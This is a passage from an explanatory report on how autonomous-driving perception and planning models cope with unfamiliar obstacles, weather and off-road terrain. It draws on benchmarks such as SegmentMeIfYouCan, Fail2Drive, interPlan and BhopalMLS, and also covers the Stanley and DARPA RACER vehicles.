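The newest family of methods uses features from large pretrained vision models. PixOOD, described in *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues, 2026), uses a general-purpose image model called DINOv2 to turn each small patch of the image into a list of numbers. During training, it condenses the patches of each known class into 1,000 typical examples. It then flags a new patch if the patch fits no known class well, judging by the distance to the nearest example and the score from a small classifier. It needs no examples of unknown objects. Results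 depend on which DINOv2 layers supply the features, and *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports the best results from layers 16 and 21 of 24. Other researchers add features from vision-language models. In *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026), this improved a mask-based detector's average precision by 6.4 points on the SegmentMeIfYouCan anomaly images.

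The results Shoeb and colleagues collected for the SegmentMeIfYouCan obstacle images show how much the field has improved. The object-level score penalises both missed objects and false detections, and a perfect score is 100.

| Method | Average precision (%) | False positives at 95% detection (%) | Object-level score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 15.7 | 16.6 | 6.3 |
| Reconstruction (image resynthesis) | 37.7 | 4.7 | 8.4 |
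| Pasted-in outliers (maximised entropy) | 85.1 | 0.75 | 48.5 |
| Mask-based (RbA), no outliers | 87.9 | 3.3 | 50.4 |
| Mask-based (RbA), with outliers | 95.1 | 0.08 | 57.4 |
| Pretrained features (PixOOD) | 88.9 | 0.30 | 50.8 |

### What the best scores leave out

By 2026 the leading methods' pixel scores were close to the maximum. In the comparison by Mu and colleagues, their own detector reached 96.6 percent average precision on the SegmentMeIfYouCan anomaly images. MultiShiftSeg did best on the obstacle images, with 95.3 percent average precision and a false-positive rate of 0.07 percent.

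Object-level scores are much lower than pixel-level scores. RbA with outliers has an almost perfect pixel score but only 57.4 for objects, and the highest object-level score in the survey by Shoeb and colleagues was 78.4. Small obstacles are part of the reason. In the Lost and Found images, where many of the objects are tiny, the LARAD detector had a false-positive rate of 11.6 percent when catching 95 percent of the anomalous pixels. PixOOD's rate was only 0.5 percent on those images but 54 percent on the SegmentMeIfYouCan anomaly images, so no one method is best everywhere.

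The road-obstacle tests also ignore everything off the road. de Martino and colleagues scored a compact version of PixOOD on the same Lost and Found frames with and without this restriction. Counting the full frame instead of only the road area cut average precision from 87.5 to 0.2 percent and raised the false-positive rate from 1.8 to 70.5 percent. If the road's location is known, a car can disregard alarms from trees and sky, but on a flooded street or an unmarked track it also has to find the road. Speed is less of a concern, because their version processed up to 75 frames a second on an embedded computer.

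There is much less evidence about darkness and bad weather, when a car would particularly need the warning. Lost and Found contains only clear-weather scenes, and in CODA 4 percent of scenes are rainy and 9 percent are at night. The SegmentMeIfYouCan obstacle images include some night and snow scenes, but Chan and colleagues left a further 85 images of night and extreme weather out of their experiments because they differed too much from the training data.

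### Detecting an object without naming it

A car can avoid a sofa without identifying it, because lidar measures the distance to the sofa's surface even if the recognition software cannot classify it. Li and colleagues used these measurements to find candidate objects for CODA. They removed the lidar points on the ground, grouped the remaining points into objects by position, and used camera-based models only to discard the background and familiar road users. In 309 scenes they had chosen without this procedure, it found 44.9 percent of the large unusual objects, compared with 8.3 percent for a standard trained detector.

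Occupancy prediction takes the idea further by dividing the space around the car into small cubes and estimating whether each is free or filled, so the sofa appears as a block of filled cubes. With cameras alone, a learned model has to infer depth from appearance, and an unfamiliar object can still mislead it. Lidar measures depth directly.

Detection based on geometry can also miss hazards. Smooth water can reflect laser pulses away from the sensor and leave a gap in the data, or it can look like flat road. In either case, the car can't tell how deep the water is. Glass lets much of the pulse through. The software may remove a low plank along with the ground points.

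A plastic bag causes the opposite error. The car detects an obstacle and stops, although it could safely have driven over the bag. To avoid this error, the car needs some knowledge of bags. Using that knowledge is closer to reasoning than to perception, and Yu and colleagues consider reasoning the growing bottleneck in automated driving, though they do not claim that perception is solved. The planner must also act on what the sensors detect, and in simulation some end-to-end models fail to respond to obstacles that lidar clearly detects.

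### The alarm problem

Almost every image in these benchmarks contains an unusual object, but almost every moment of real driving does not. Suppose that one frame in 100,000 holds a true hazard, and that a detector catches 95 percent of hazards and gives a false alarm on 1 percent of ordinary frames. Ten million frames then contain 100 hazards, of which the detector catches 95. It also gives 99,999 false alarms. The share of alarms that are right is:

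95 ÷ (95 + 99,999) ≈ 0.00095, or about 1 in 1,000

At ten frames a second, the car would average one false alarm every ten seconds. For half of the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 frame in 100,000.

The result depends heavily on what counts as a hazard. In the largest dataset behind CODA, about 0.1 percent of scenes contained an unusual object that was in the way or about to be. At that frequency, about one in 12 of the same detector's alarms would be correct. But many of those objects were cones and barriers, which drivers meet every day.

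Combining frames can greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose the car responds only after three alarms in a row, and that errors in successive frames are independent. The chance of three false alarms is then one in a million, while the chance of catching a hazard falls only to 86 percent. If one three-frame stretch in 100,000 contains a hazard, about 90 percent of the car's responses are to real hazards.

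Errors in successive frames are correlated, because a patch of fresh tar that looks like an obstacle in one frame will probably look like one in the next. If each false alarm has a 50 percent chance of recurring in the following frame, only about 1 alarm in 290 is correct. The software must also recognise that successive detections belong to the same object, which is harder when the object's label keeps changing, as happened before Uber's fatal crash in 2018.

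A second sensor is useful because it tends to make different mistakes. A shadow may trigger a false alarm from a camera, but it has no height for lidar to measure. If a camera detector and a lidar detector each had the error rates above, with independent errors, and both had to agree before raising an alarm, about 1 alarm in 12 would be correct. The car would then miss nearly 10 percent of hazards, including any that only one sensor can register. If either detector could raise an alarm alone, the car would catch 99.75 percent of hazards, but only about 1 alarm in 2,000 would be correct.

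Measured gains from combining sensors are smaller than this. In *ReinSeg*, Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026) tested a combination of lidar and eight cameras on 194 million lidar points from real roads, of which 87,499 belonged to unexpected objects. When set to catch 95 percent of those 87,499 points, an earlier lidar-only detector wrongly flagged 67.5 million ordinary points, and the combined system wrongly flagged 20.6 million. The combined system still produced about 250 false points for every correct one, although grouping the points into objects would probably remove many stray ones.

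Most of the improvement came from sources other than the cameras. Adapting the lidar model to the new dataset had already reduced the number of false points to 24.9 million. Adding images raised average precision from 30.0 to 35.7 percent, but precision was still 35.0 percent when Zhang and colleagues substituted pictures from elsewhere on the same drive. Much of the benefit of adding images therefore seems not to depend on their showing the obstacle itself.

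A car can tolerate more false alarms when its response to them is mild. Checking the next few frames has almost no downside and slowing slightly has little, so a car can do either on weak evidence. Braking hard in fast traffic could cause a crash, so an alarm that is right once in 1,000 times would not justify it.

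## Closed-loop tests in simulation: the same road with one thing changed

Detecting an obstacle only helps if the car then responds to it sensibly. To test the response, researchers let a model drive down a simulated street, change one thing in the scene, and let the model drive down it again. If the model does well the first time and badly the second, the change probably caused the failure. Models that do well on standard benchmarks have failed after changes that would hardly trouble a human driver, such as removing the cones from a construction site.

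Shorter tests can miss such failures. In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) replaced a planner's camera images with stored information from earlier drives at the same place, so it had the road layout but no view of the current traffic. NAVSIM, a popular benchmark, scores a single four-second plan against recorded traffic. The planner scored 91.1 on it, compared with 93.7 for the version with cameras. The gap was much larger on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark.

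### How Fail2Drive works

Most academic closed-loop research uses CARLA, a free driving simulator that runs on a game engine. Models usually train on the same kinds of scenario they are later tested on, so a good score may reflect memorisation. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) introduces a benchmark that measures how much of a model's driving skill carries over to new scenarios.

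Fail2Drive has 200 routes through one large simulated town, with an average length of 219 metres. They form 100 pairs. One route in each pair is an ordinary CARLA situation. The other has the same road, traffic settings and destination, plus one change that standard CARLA does not include. The changes come from 17 new scenario classes, in four categories:

- New behaviour. The car has to do something it rarely or never did in training, such as wait at a completely blocked road.
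- Sideways avoidance. The car has to steer around an unfamiliar obstacle, or a familiar one in an odd position.
- Braking for unfamiliar things. A deer crosses instead of a pedestrian, or snow covers part of a stop sign.
- Ignoring irrelevant objects. A construction site stands beside the road, or a bus stop carries a picture of a child, and the car should simply drive on.

Developers may not train on the new scenarios, but they may use models pretrained on general images and text.

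The scoring follows Bench2Drive, whose formulas Ling, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BLUE*, set out. For each route, the tester takes the percentage of the route that the car completed and multiplies it by a penalty factor below 1 for every infraction, such as a collision. The driving score is the average over all routes. The success rate is the percentage of routes that the car finishes in time without any infraction. Fail2Drive combines the two in a harmonic mean:

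harmonic mean = 2 × driving score × success rate ÷ (driving score + success rate)

Suppose a car finishes one route cleanly and finishes another route but has a collision on the way, with a penalty factor of 0.6. The routes score 100 and 60, so the driving score is 80. The success rate is 50 percent, and the harmonic mean of the driving score and success rate is 61.5. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower of the two numbers, and it is zero if the car never completes a route cleanly.

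### Seven models on familiar and changed routes

Gerstenecker and colleagues tested seven learned models and one rule-based driver three times each. Cells with an arrow show the result on the familiar routes, then the result on the changed ones.

| Model | Input | Success rate (%) | Harmonic mean | Relative change in harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 39.1 → 31.4 | 30.3 → 27.5 | −9.1% |
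| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3 → 27.6 | 41.2 → 33.9 | −17.6% |
| Orion | Six cameras, with a language model | 52.0 → 46.0 | 52.5 → 48.5 | −7.7% |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7 → 56.7 | 72.4 → 61.5 | −15.1% |
| SimLingo | One camera, with a vision-language model | 79.3 → 55.0 | 80.9 → 62.2 | −23.1% |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar | 78.5 → 61.1 | 80.8 → 67.5 | −16.5% |
| PlanT 2.0 | True object positions | 85.0 → 58.0 | 86.4 → 64.8 | −25.0% |
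| Rule-based expert | Simulator data | 97.0 → 95.3 | 96.3 → 94.6 | −1.7% |

The learned models' average success rate fell from about 63 to 48 percent. In relative terms, their success rates fell by 22.8 percent on average and their harmonic means by 16.3 percent.

The researchers then looked at each category for the four models that drove reliably on familiar routes: HiP-AD, SimLingo, TransFuser++ and PlanT 2.0. The harmonic mean fell by 53.6 percent for new behaviour, 33.6 percent for sideways avoidance and 7.2 percent for braking. For irrelevant objects, the four models' changes averaged a drop of about 4 percent, although HiP-AD improved slightly.

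The gap between new behaviour and braking is partly due to the test design. The familiar version of a braking route also requires the car to brake, for a pedestrian instead of a deer, whereas the familiar version of a blocked-road route is just an open road. The drop for new behaviour therefore reflects both the unfamiliarity of the task and its greater difficulty. Still, the results are consistent with models coping fairly well when an unfamiliar object calls for a response they have already practised.

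Even braking depended on some odd details. TransFuser++ and HiP-AD were more likely to react correctly to animals with long, human-like legs, such as deer and zebras, than to pigs and crocodiles. HiP-AD sometimes drew its "pedestrian" box around the animal's legs. SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 had more collisions when an ordinary car took their right of way at a junction than when an emergency vehicle did. In standard CARLA, only emergency vehicles do this.

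SimLingo's stop-sign infractions rose from 6 to 33 percent of scenarios when the signs were partly covered. The failures were less serious than this increase suggests, because the car still recognised the signs but stopped too far from the line, which CARLA counts as an infraction.

### Four failures

In the blocked-road test, trucks, vans or hay bales close the whole road, and the car should stop and wait until the simulator removes them after 60 seconds. TransFuser++ did best of the four models, but its harmonic mean fell by 26.7 percent, and PlanT 2.0's fell by 69.5 percent. In one run, TransFuser++ detected a vehicle across its path but planned to continue at full speed. Every obstacle in the training scenarios left a way past, so the models had no examples of waiting for an obstacle to clear.

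**The wall with a printed road.** A large wall stands across the road, and in four out of five cases it carries a life-size photograph of a road. All four models' scores fell from around 100 to zero. In one run, SimLingo followed the road in the photograph and identified a car in it. But the photograph cannot fully explain the failures, because a score of zero means that the models also failed at the remaining wall, which was plain brick. TransFuser++ also had lidar, which can measure a flat surface whatever is printed on it, and PlanT 2.0 receives no camera images.

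**The construction site with parts missing.** TransFuser++ scored 33 on the normal site and zero once the researchers removed the main warning sign. PlanT 2.0 reacted to the cones but not the sign, so its score fell from 100 to zero when they removed the cones but kept the sign. SimLingo's score fell less, from 76 to 56. Road crews set out real work zones in many different ways, so a car that depended on one element of the layout would be dangerous.

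**Pedestrians in the lane.** A small group walks along the road ahead of the car, which should follow at a distance or overtake safely. The models often drove too close and hit the pedestrians when the group paused. SimLingo's score fell from 98.5 to 19.7, and it had a collision in 87 percent of runs. It did slow down, but the text it generated often described a car or cyclist that was not there. It seems to have learned to follow vehicles but not slow-moving obstacles in general.

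These shortcuts are like the dashboard light example from de Haan and colleagues, except that the misleading cue is part of the street. In CARLA, cones and a blocked lane almost always appear together, so a model can do well by reacting to the cones. When the researchers put other objects in the lane, three of the four models scored between 11 and 12 and TransFuser++ scored 23. Many of those objects came from the same graphics library as the standard obstacles, so an unfamiliar visual style is unlikely to explain the failures.

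PlanT 2.0 also made the opposite mistake. It swerved widely around a single mailbox on the centre line that was not in its way, probably because the mailbox stood where a cone would stand at a CARLA construction site. A model that was merely too cautious would also have avoided the warning sign, so the two mistakes together suggest that PlanT 2.0 had not learned to check whether its own path is clear.

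### Correct positions and the wrong reaction

PlanT 2.0 is especially informative because it does not have to recognise anything. The simulator gives it a simple map and a list of nearby objects with their true positions and sizes. When it drives into something on that list, the fault lies in planning, and better detectors would not have helped.

Its designers had already found many of its shortcuts. In *PlanT 2.0*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) edited the list of objects and observed how the planned path changed. When they moved a construction site to the opposite lane, the model still planned a detour as if the site were in front of it. When they placed the car closer to an obstacle than usual, the model did not plan a sharper turn, and its path ran into the obstacle.

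They also turned the car on the spot while oncoming traffic blocked the overtaking lane. When the car pointed straight ahead, the model planned to wait. When the car was rotated by about 10 to 15 degrees, the planned speed jumped to normal driving speed, although the oncoming cars were still there. The model had learned from a rule-based expert that started to turn out only when the road was clear, so in the training data, being at an angle was a reliable sign that it was safe to go.

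The expert's driving habits explain many of the other failures. It took almost the same path around every obstacle and passed very close, so a small error by the model was enough to cause a scrape. The training data contained only successful drives, and after a collision the model often kept accelerating. The researchers recommend more kinds of obstacle and more variation in the expert's driving. The failures look more like the result of narrow training than a fundamental limit on learned planning, although nobody can list every obstacle in advance.

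In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) restricted what their expert could use, because an expert can react to things its student cannot detect. They then trained a new model, TFv6, on the expert's driving. By November 2026, TFv6 and BridgeDrive were the two best models on Fail2Drive.

### Language models and hand-written rules

The results for SimLingo and Orion are not good evidence about whether broad pretraining helps with unfamiliar situations. SimLingo started from a pretrained vision-language model and still lost 23.1 percent, while Orion, which also includes a language model, lost only 7.7 percent, the least of the seven.

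Orion scored only 52.5 on familiar routes. It already failed on about half of them, so its score had less room to fall. TCP, which has no language model, had the second-smallest drop and the lowest starting score. On the sideways-avoidance routes, Orion's harmonic mean rose by 48 percent when the obstacles became unfamiliar, and UniAD's rose by 84 percent, from about 7 to 13. Those increases look like noise in low scores. Moving Orion from Bench2Drive to Fail2Drive's familiar routes, another set of ordinary routes, lowered its driving score from 77.8 to 53.0, a much larger drop than the unusual changes caused.

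SimLingo's language model has only about a billion parameters, so its failure is weak evidence of what a much larger one could do. Ling and colleagues ran SimLingo on Bench2Drive with and without its written commentary. Generating the commentary improved driving on 14.5 percent of routes, made it worse on 23.6 percent and had no clear effect on the rest. When they added a small network that switched the commentary on only where it seemed useful, the success rate rose from 67.3 to 76.2 percent. Both modes used the same pretrained network, so the experiment measures the value of describing the scene while driving, not the value of pretraining. The scenarios were also familiar.

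The rule-based expert's score of 94.6 shows that a car can complete the routes, which makes the learned models' failures harder to blame on the routes. It does not show that hand-written rules handle surprises better than learned models, because Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended the expert to cover the new scenarios, partly to check that each route was solvable. The expert also reads the state of the simulation directly.

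The same expert did badly on an obstacle its developers had not prepared it for. Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026), in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, placed a vending machine sticking out about half a metre into the lane, leaving at least 2.32 metres for a car 1.84 metres wide. The expert hit the machine in all 36 runs. So did TFv6 and BridgeDrive, which had learned from the expert's demonstrations. HiP-AD passed cleanly in 20 of its 36 runs.

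An older benchmark, interPlan, is a fairer comparison of rules and learning because nobody adapted the planners to it. *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues, 2024) builds the benchmark by adding obstacles, jaywalkers, crashed cars or a new destination to traffic scenes from nuPlan, a large collection of real recordings. The planners received lists of objects instead of images. PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner, scored 92 on common scenes and 42 on the 80 altered ones. The two best learned planners each scored 25 on the altered scenes, down from 54 and 73. Seven of the eight planners scored zero at accident sites, where they had to treat the crashed cars as immobile and drive around them.

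PDM-Closed was the best of the eight planners, but it cannot change lanes. In the 30 scenes that required a lane change, it never reached the lane it needed, yet it still scored 62 for driving safely and smoothly. Its lead over the learned planners therefore comes partly from points awarded for cautious driving.

Hallgarten and colleagues also let a language model choose the manoeuvre, such as "merge left" or "stop and wait", and left the exact path to PDM-Closed. The score rose to 53 with a small Llama model, but a larger one reached only 48 and GPT-3.5 only 40, below PDM-Closed alone. The combined planner sometimes alternated between overtaking and waiting until it got stuck. These language models are several generations old, so the result shows at most that adding general knowledge to a planner can help but doesn't always.

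### Knowing when to stop

Fail2Drive compares two versions of a road. Bulat and colleagues instead changed one measurement in small steps to find where each model's behaviour changes. In one test, two parked cars left a gap that shrank from 3.64 metres to nothing over 12 steps. They classed gaps under 2.30 metres as blocked, to allow for mirrors and a safety margin.

TFv6 and TransFuser++ stopped in all 12 runs at blocked gaps, and HiP-AD stopped in 11. These results are better than expected from Fail2Drive's results on blocked roads, possibly because parked cars are familiar obstacles in CARLA. SimLingo and BridgeDrive never stopped, even when the gap was completely closed. BridgeDrive pushed one parked car 55 metres.

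The standard driving score is a poor measure here because it can reward a model for forcing its way through a blocked gap. SimLingo did this and averaged 52.2, while the models and the expert that always stopped averaged between 37.8 and 40.6. Collisions and unfinished routes both lower the score, but in this case failing to finish lowered it more. Fail2Drive partly avoids this problem by removing the obstacle after a minute and by including the success rate, which gives no credit for a run with a collision.

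Bulat and colleagues propose a different measure, decision accuracy, which averages how often the car passes cleanly when there is room and how often it stops when there isn't. A car that always stops would score 0.5. Over the gap test and two tests of left turns across oncoming traffic, TFv6 scored 0.60, the highest of the learned models, while SimLingo scored 0.28 and BridgeDrive 0.26. The turns were hardest. In 29 cases where the gaps between oncoming cars were too short, the expert waited 13 times, TFv6 six times and BridgeDrive three times, while the other learned models never waited.

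Training can also remove a system's ability to stop when its path is blocked. The same researchers tested a warehouse robot at gaps between stacks of cartons. At first it stopped at all 15 blocked gaps but got through only 11 of 35 passable ones. After further training in other aisles, it passed cleanly through all 35 but drove into the stacks at all 15 blocked gaps, a failure that a developer counting only successful passes would have missed.

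### Limits of the simulated tests

*LaWanle* (2026), another driving benchmark, leaves out CARLA tests because the simulator's game-engine images and small number of scripted scenes let a model overfit to it. That is a good reason to distrust high scores in CARLA. It is a weaker objection to Fail2Drive, which is designed to expose that overfitting, but the size of the drop may still be specific to CARLA.

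Gerstenecker and colleagues argue that robustness in CARLA is necessary but not sufficient for real-world robustness, and they do not claim that their results carry over directly to real roads. Calling it necessary seems too strong, because a system trained on real video might fail in CARLA only because the graphics differ from that video.

The evidence for an overall decline in Fail2Drive is much stronger than the evidence for any single failure. The 100 pairs are split across 17 classes, which leaves only about six per class, and a specific change such as the missing cones appears in even fewer. CARLA's results also vary between runs. When Bulat and colleagues repeated one scenario five times with the same settings, the driving score was either 53.7 or 32.2. Small differences between models therefore mean little, though a fall from 100 to zero is hard to explain by chance.

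A simulator can also miss bad driving that happens to end well. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* that a planner may accelerate when it should yield and still avoid a simulated collision.

The largest gap in the evidence is that it covers only research models and no commercially deployed systems. PlanT 2.0 learned from about 500,000 simulated samples with very few kinds of obstacle, whereas a commercial fleet encounters real work zones every day. Waymo's separate path-checking layer might stop a car in front of hay bales even if the main planner had never encountered any. The failure rates in these tests are therefore a poor guide to how often a robotaxi would fail at a blocked road.

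## Off-road and unmarked roads: what carries over from city driving

A dirt track is a demanding test of how much a learned driving system's skill carries over from city streets. The surface, edges, objects and informal rules all change at once, whereas a blocked lane or a missing cone changes only one thing on a familiar street. Researchers have trained models in orderly cities and tested them on rougher or less orderly roads. The models usually do much worse there, but a modest amount of local training data often restores most of the lost performance.

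### What changes when the paved road ends

On a city street, kerbs and lane lines show where a car may go, and nearly all of the surface between them is safe to drive on. Off the road, the vehicle has to work out which ground can support it. Min, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Off-Road Autonomous Driving*, add that GPS is often unreliable there, so the vehicle may also be unable to locate itself precisely.

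Lidar can stop a car from hitting a sofa its software cannot identify, but it is less reliable for judging where a vehicle can drive on natural ground. Laser pulses bounce off tall grass much as they bounce off a fence, although the vehicle could drive through the grass. A ditch causes the opposite problem because it returns very little signal. Suppose a lidar is mounted 2 metres above the ground on a vehicle travelling at 10 metres a second, and a ditch 1 metre wide lies 30 metres ahead, three seconds away. The line of sight falls 2 metres over the 30 metres to the near edge, so it falls only another 7 centimetres before it reaches the far wall. The lidar can therefore detect only the top 7 centimetres of that wall, whether the ditch is 10 centimetres or a metre deep.

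Even a perfect 3D map would leave out how the ground behaves under the wheels. Mud and loose sand reduce grip, a side slope can roll a vehicle over, and heavy wheels cut ruts that make the track worse for later vehicles. *Model Predictive Control for Aggressive Driving Over Uneven Terrain* (2023) puts the safe speed for crossing a ditch at 1 to 3 metres a second, for a vehicle that otherwise drove at 7 to 10. A planner that slows down for every ditch loses a lot of time on shallow ones. When the planner ignored wheel slip, it overestimated the vehicle's speed at the top of a rise and predicted that the wheels would leave the ground.

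### From terrain to a path

Traversability is how easily and safely a particular vehicle can cross a piece of ground. Software usually divides the ground ahead into a grid and gives each cell a cost, low for easy ground and infinite for something like a tree. The planner then searches this cost map for the path with the lowest total cost.

In a simple version, each cell's cost is:

crossing time in seconds + probability of getting stuck × 1,000

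The 1,000 is the number of seconds lost while somebody rescues the vehicle. If the cells are 5 metres long, gravel takes 1 second at 5 metres a second, and short grass takes 2 seconds at half that speed. Tall grass also takes 2 seconds, but it may hide a rock, and a 0.2 percent chance of getting stuck adds an expected 2 seconds, for a total of 4. A ditch takes 5 seconds at 1 metre a second, and a 1 percent chance of getting stuck adds an expected 10, for a total of 15.

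| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far row | Gravel: 1 | Goal, short grass: 2 | Short grass: 2 |
| Middle row | Gravel: 1 | Ditch: 15 | Tall grass: 4 |
| Near row | Gravel: 1 | Start | Short grass: 2 |

The vehicle can move forwards or sideways, and the cost of a route is the sum of the costs of the cells it enters. The route straight ahead totals 15 + 2 = 17, the route through the tall grass totals 2 + 4 + 2 + 2 = 10, and the route over the gravel totals 1 + 1 + 1 + 2 = 5, so the planner chooses the gravel.

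If the software mistakes the ditch for short grass, the planner calculates a cost of only 4 for driving straight ahead and sends the vehicle into the ditch. Now suppose the software identifies the ditch correctly, but a fallen tree blocks the gravel. The best route is then through the tall grass, but software that treats tall grass as solid will rule it out, leaving only the ditch. In both cases the planner works correctly, and the mistake comes from the terrain estimate.

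Engineers can set the costs by hand or have a model learn them. *TravSUITE* (2026) uses inverse reinforcement learning, which finds costs that would give the routes a driver chose the lowest total cost. The system also fills in parts of the map its sensors have missed. In field tests, combining this with extra caution where the model was uncertain reduced navigation errors by 80 percent and increased speeds by 5 percent.

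### Stanley and the Grand Challenges

Researchers were teaching vehicles to judge terrain before modern deep learning. In 2004 DARPA, the US defence research agency, held a race for driverless vehicles in the Mojave Desert. *Joint Attention in Driver-Pedestrian Interaction* (2018) gives the length of the course as 240 kilometres. No vehicle finished, and the best, from Carnegie Mellon University, covered less than 12 kilometres. The next year five vehicles completed a course of 212 kilometres. Stanley, a converted Volkswagen from Stanford University, won in just under seven hours, at an average of about 19 miles an hour.

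Stanley's lasers could judge the ground reliably only to about 22 metres, which was too short for its higher speeds. The Stanford team, led by Sebastian Thrun, used the lasers to teach the camera:

1. The lasers found a flat patch of ground just ahead of the vehicle.
2. The software recorded the colours of that patch in the camera image.
3. It marked more distant ground of similar colours as drivable.
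4. It kept updating the colours, so it could adapt when grey gravel gave way to red dirt.

This extended Stanley's view to about 70 metres. It was an early example of self-supervised learning, in which a system produces its own training labels. The system could still classify a boulder the same colour as the track as drivable until it came within laser range, so Stanley steered by its lasers and used the camera's longer view mainly to choose its speed.

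DARPA had also made the task easier by giving the teams a list of GPS points along the route shortly before the start, so Stanley only had to work out how to drive it. In 2007 DARPA moved its challenge to an urban setting, and most commercial development since then has also been in cities.

### Testing city-trained models elsewhere

Public training data is also heavily urban. *Knowledge Distillation for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) merged the available urban datasets into one collection and the off-road datasets into another. The urban collection was 36 times the size of Cityscapes, while the off-road collection was only about twice the size of GOOSE, the dataset it started from. The largest addition to GOOSE, RELLIS-3D, had 6,000 labelled frames, but they showed just five scenes and were taken less than a metre apart.

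Most transfer tests report a score called intersection over union. For each class, the tester counts the pixels or lidar points that both the model and the human labeller assigned to that class, and divides by the number that at least one of them assigned to it. If each marks 100 pixels as road and they agree on 80, the score for road is 80 ÷ 120, or 67 percent. The overall score is the average over all classes.

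*Vision-Based Perception for Autonomous Vehicles in Off-Road Environment Using Deep Learning* (2025) compares four networks trained on Cityscapes with nine trained on about 4,500 images of unpaved Brazilian roads and an off-road track. On new images from Brazil, the Cityscapes networks scored 31 to 58 percent overall and 59 to 66 percent for the road. The locally trained networks scored 81 to 87 percent overall and about 96 percent for the road.

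That comparison probably exaggerates the effect of the training data, because the local networks also had a different design and the city networks date from about 2018. One city network scored only 9 percent for cars. A car looks much the same on dirt as on tarmac, so something besides the road surface must have contributed.

Chauhan, Kumar and Lohani (2026) made a cleaner comparison in *BhopalMLS* by using the same two pretrained networks throughout. They scanned about 10 kilometres of narrow, crowded streets in the Indian city of Bhopal with lidar. They then trained the networks further, either on these scans or on one of four existing datasets. The percentage ranges below cover the two networks.

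| Other dataset | Trained and tested on it | Trained on it, tested in Bhopal | Trained in Bhopal, tested on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticKITTI (Germany) | 75–77 | 12–36 | 32–40 |
| Paris-Lille-3D (France) | 83–85 | 27–31 | 49–56 |
| Toronto-3D (Canada) | 87–88 | 39–52 | 75–77 |
| Ke-MLS (semi-urban India) | 67–68 | 33–34 | 49–57 |

Networks trained in Bhopal scored 71 percent there. The number of classes differs between rows, so only scores in the same row can be compared fairly. The German figures are the hardest to interpret, because the German data came from a spinning lidar on a car, while the Bhopal team carried a handheld scanner on foot or on a slow two-wheeler. But in all four pairs, models trained in Bhopal and tested on the other dataset did better than models trained on the other dataset and tested in Bhopal. This was true even for the French pair, where the other dataset had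 denser scans.

To find out why, Chauhan and colleagues retrained the networks on equal-sized subsets of the Bhopal data. Using only regularly shaped streets did not change the scores on other datasets. Reducing every class to its most common type, which left two-wheelers as the only vehicles, cut the average score by 13 points. Keeping cars instead of two-wheelers recovered 7.5 of those points. The advantage therefore seems to come from the range of objects in the data. Streets in Bhopal have auto-rickshaws and handcarts as well as cars, and training data from Germany probably contains no handcarts. *IDD* (2018), which introduced the India Driving Dataset, had already reported a similar asymmetry with camera images. A model trained on Indian roads did better on Cityscapes than a model trained on Cityscapes did on Indian roads.

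Local training can also help with familiar objects. In *The Urban Vision Hackathon Dataset and Models* (2025), a detector trained on everyday photographs scored 0.40 out of 1 on cars, buses and trucks in images from Bengaluru, and one trained on local images scored 0.67. The Bengaluru images came from fixed traffic cameras, so part of the gain may be due to learning the cameras' high viewpoint.

Driving models can also lose accuracy when they move between two well-planned cities, so rough ground may not explain every drop. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) tested a planner trained only on recordings from Boston. In Boston, its path was on average 0.61 metres from the human driver's. In three districts of Singapore, where people drive on the left, the error was between 1.06 and 1.32 metres. When the model adjusted itself during the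 test, it recovered 10 to 36 percent of the lost accuracy.

Models trained off-road can also do poorly in unfamiliar conditions. *OT-Drive* (Zhao, Li et al., 2026) tested networks that mark drivable ground, using ORFD, a dataset of Chinese woodland, farmland, grassland and countryside. Three existing networks scored between 91 and 94 percent in familiar conditions. In combinations of weather, light and road type missing from the training data, one still scored 89 percent, but the other two fell to 68 and 69 percent. The networks often misjudged flat ground on gravel and dirt roads, which the researchers attribute to a bias learned from flat areas in the training images.

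The accuracy of their own method fell only from 95.4 to 95.2 percent. It uses a pretrained vision-language model to estimate the weather, the time of day and the road type separately, so it can recognise a snowy dirt road at night even if those features appeared only separately in its training data. Zhao and colleagues then tested it on unfamiliar conditions in ORAD-3D, Min and colleagues' larger off-road dataset. It scored 89.8 percent after training only on ORFD, and 89.9 percent after training on ORAD-3D itself, with almost five times as many frames. These results are encouraging, but the unfamiliar conditions covered only two scenes in ORFD and four in ORAD-3D. The method also depends on a fixed list of conditions, so it has no category for a surface missing from the list.

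### RACER and current off-road vehicles

DARPA returned to off-road driving in 2021 with RACER, a programme to develop driving software that could work in many kinds of vehicle without GPS or a prepared map. NREC's *Pushing Limits of Off-Road Autonomy in DARPA's RACER Program* (2022) describes an early test in which an all-terrain vehicle drove through high grass and over ruts while avoiding trees, ditches and lakes.

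In RACER's third experiment, at Fort Irwin in the Mojave Desert, teams completed more than 55 driverless runs of roughly four to 11 miles. The vehicles reached about 25 miles an hour and covered 246 miles in 24.6 hours, according to HSToday. Their average of 10 miles an hour was about half of Stanley's, but Stanley mostly followed desert roads, while rocks, bushes, ditches and trees slowed the RACER vehicles.

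For the second phase, DARPA (2023) asked for twice the speed, longer courses and fewer interventions, in which a human safety operator has to take over. It also extended the programme to much larger, 12-ton vehicles, according to DARPA's *RACER Speeds Into a Second Phase With Robotic Fleet Expansion* (2024).

By November 2025, soldiers were using the smaller vehicles for long-range reconnaissance in a training exercise. DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026) says that the vehicles crossed complex terrain without human intervention in the final tests, and that retraining the system for a new environment now takes a day instead of weeks. DARPA ran the programme and published no speeds, distances or intervention counts with these claims, so it is hard to tell how much the vehicles improved after 2023. The faster retraining is a practical gain if the claim is accurate, but it implies that the system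 still needs new data when the terrain changes.

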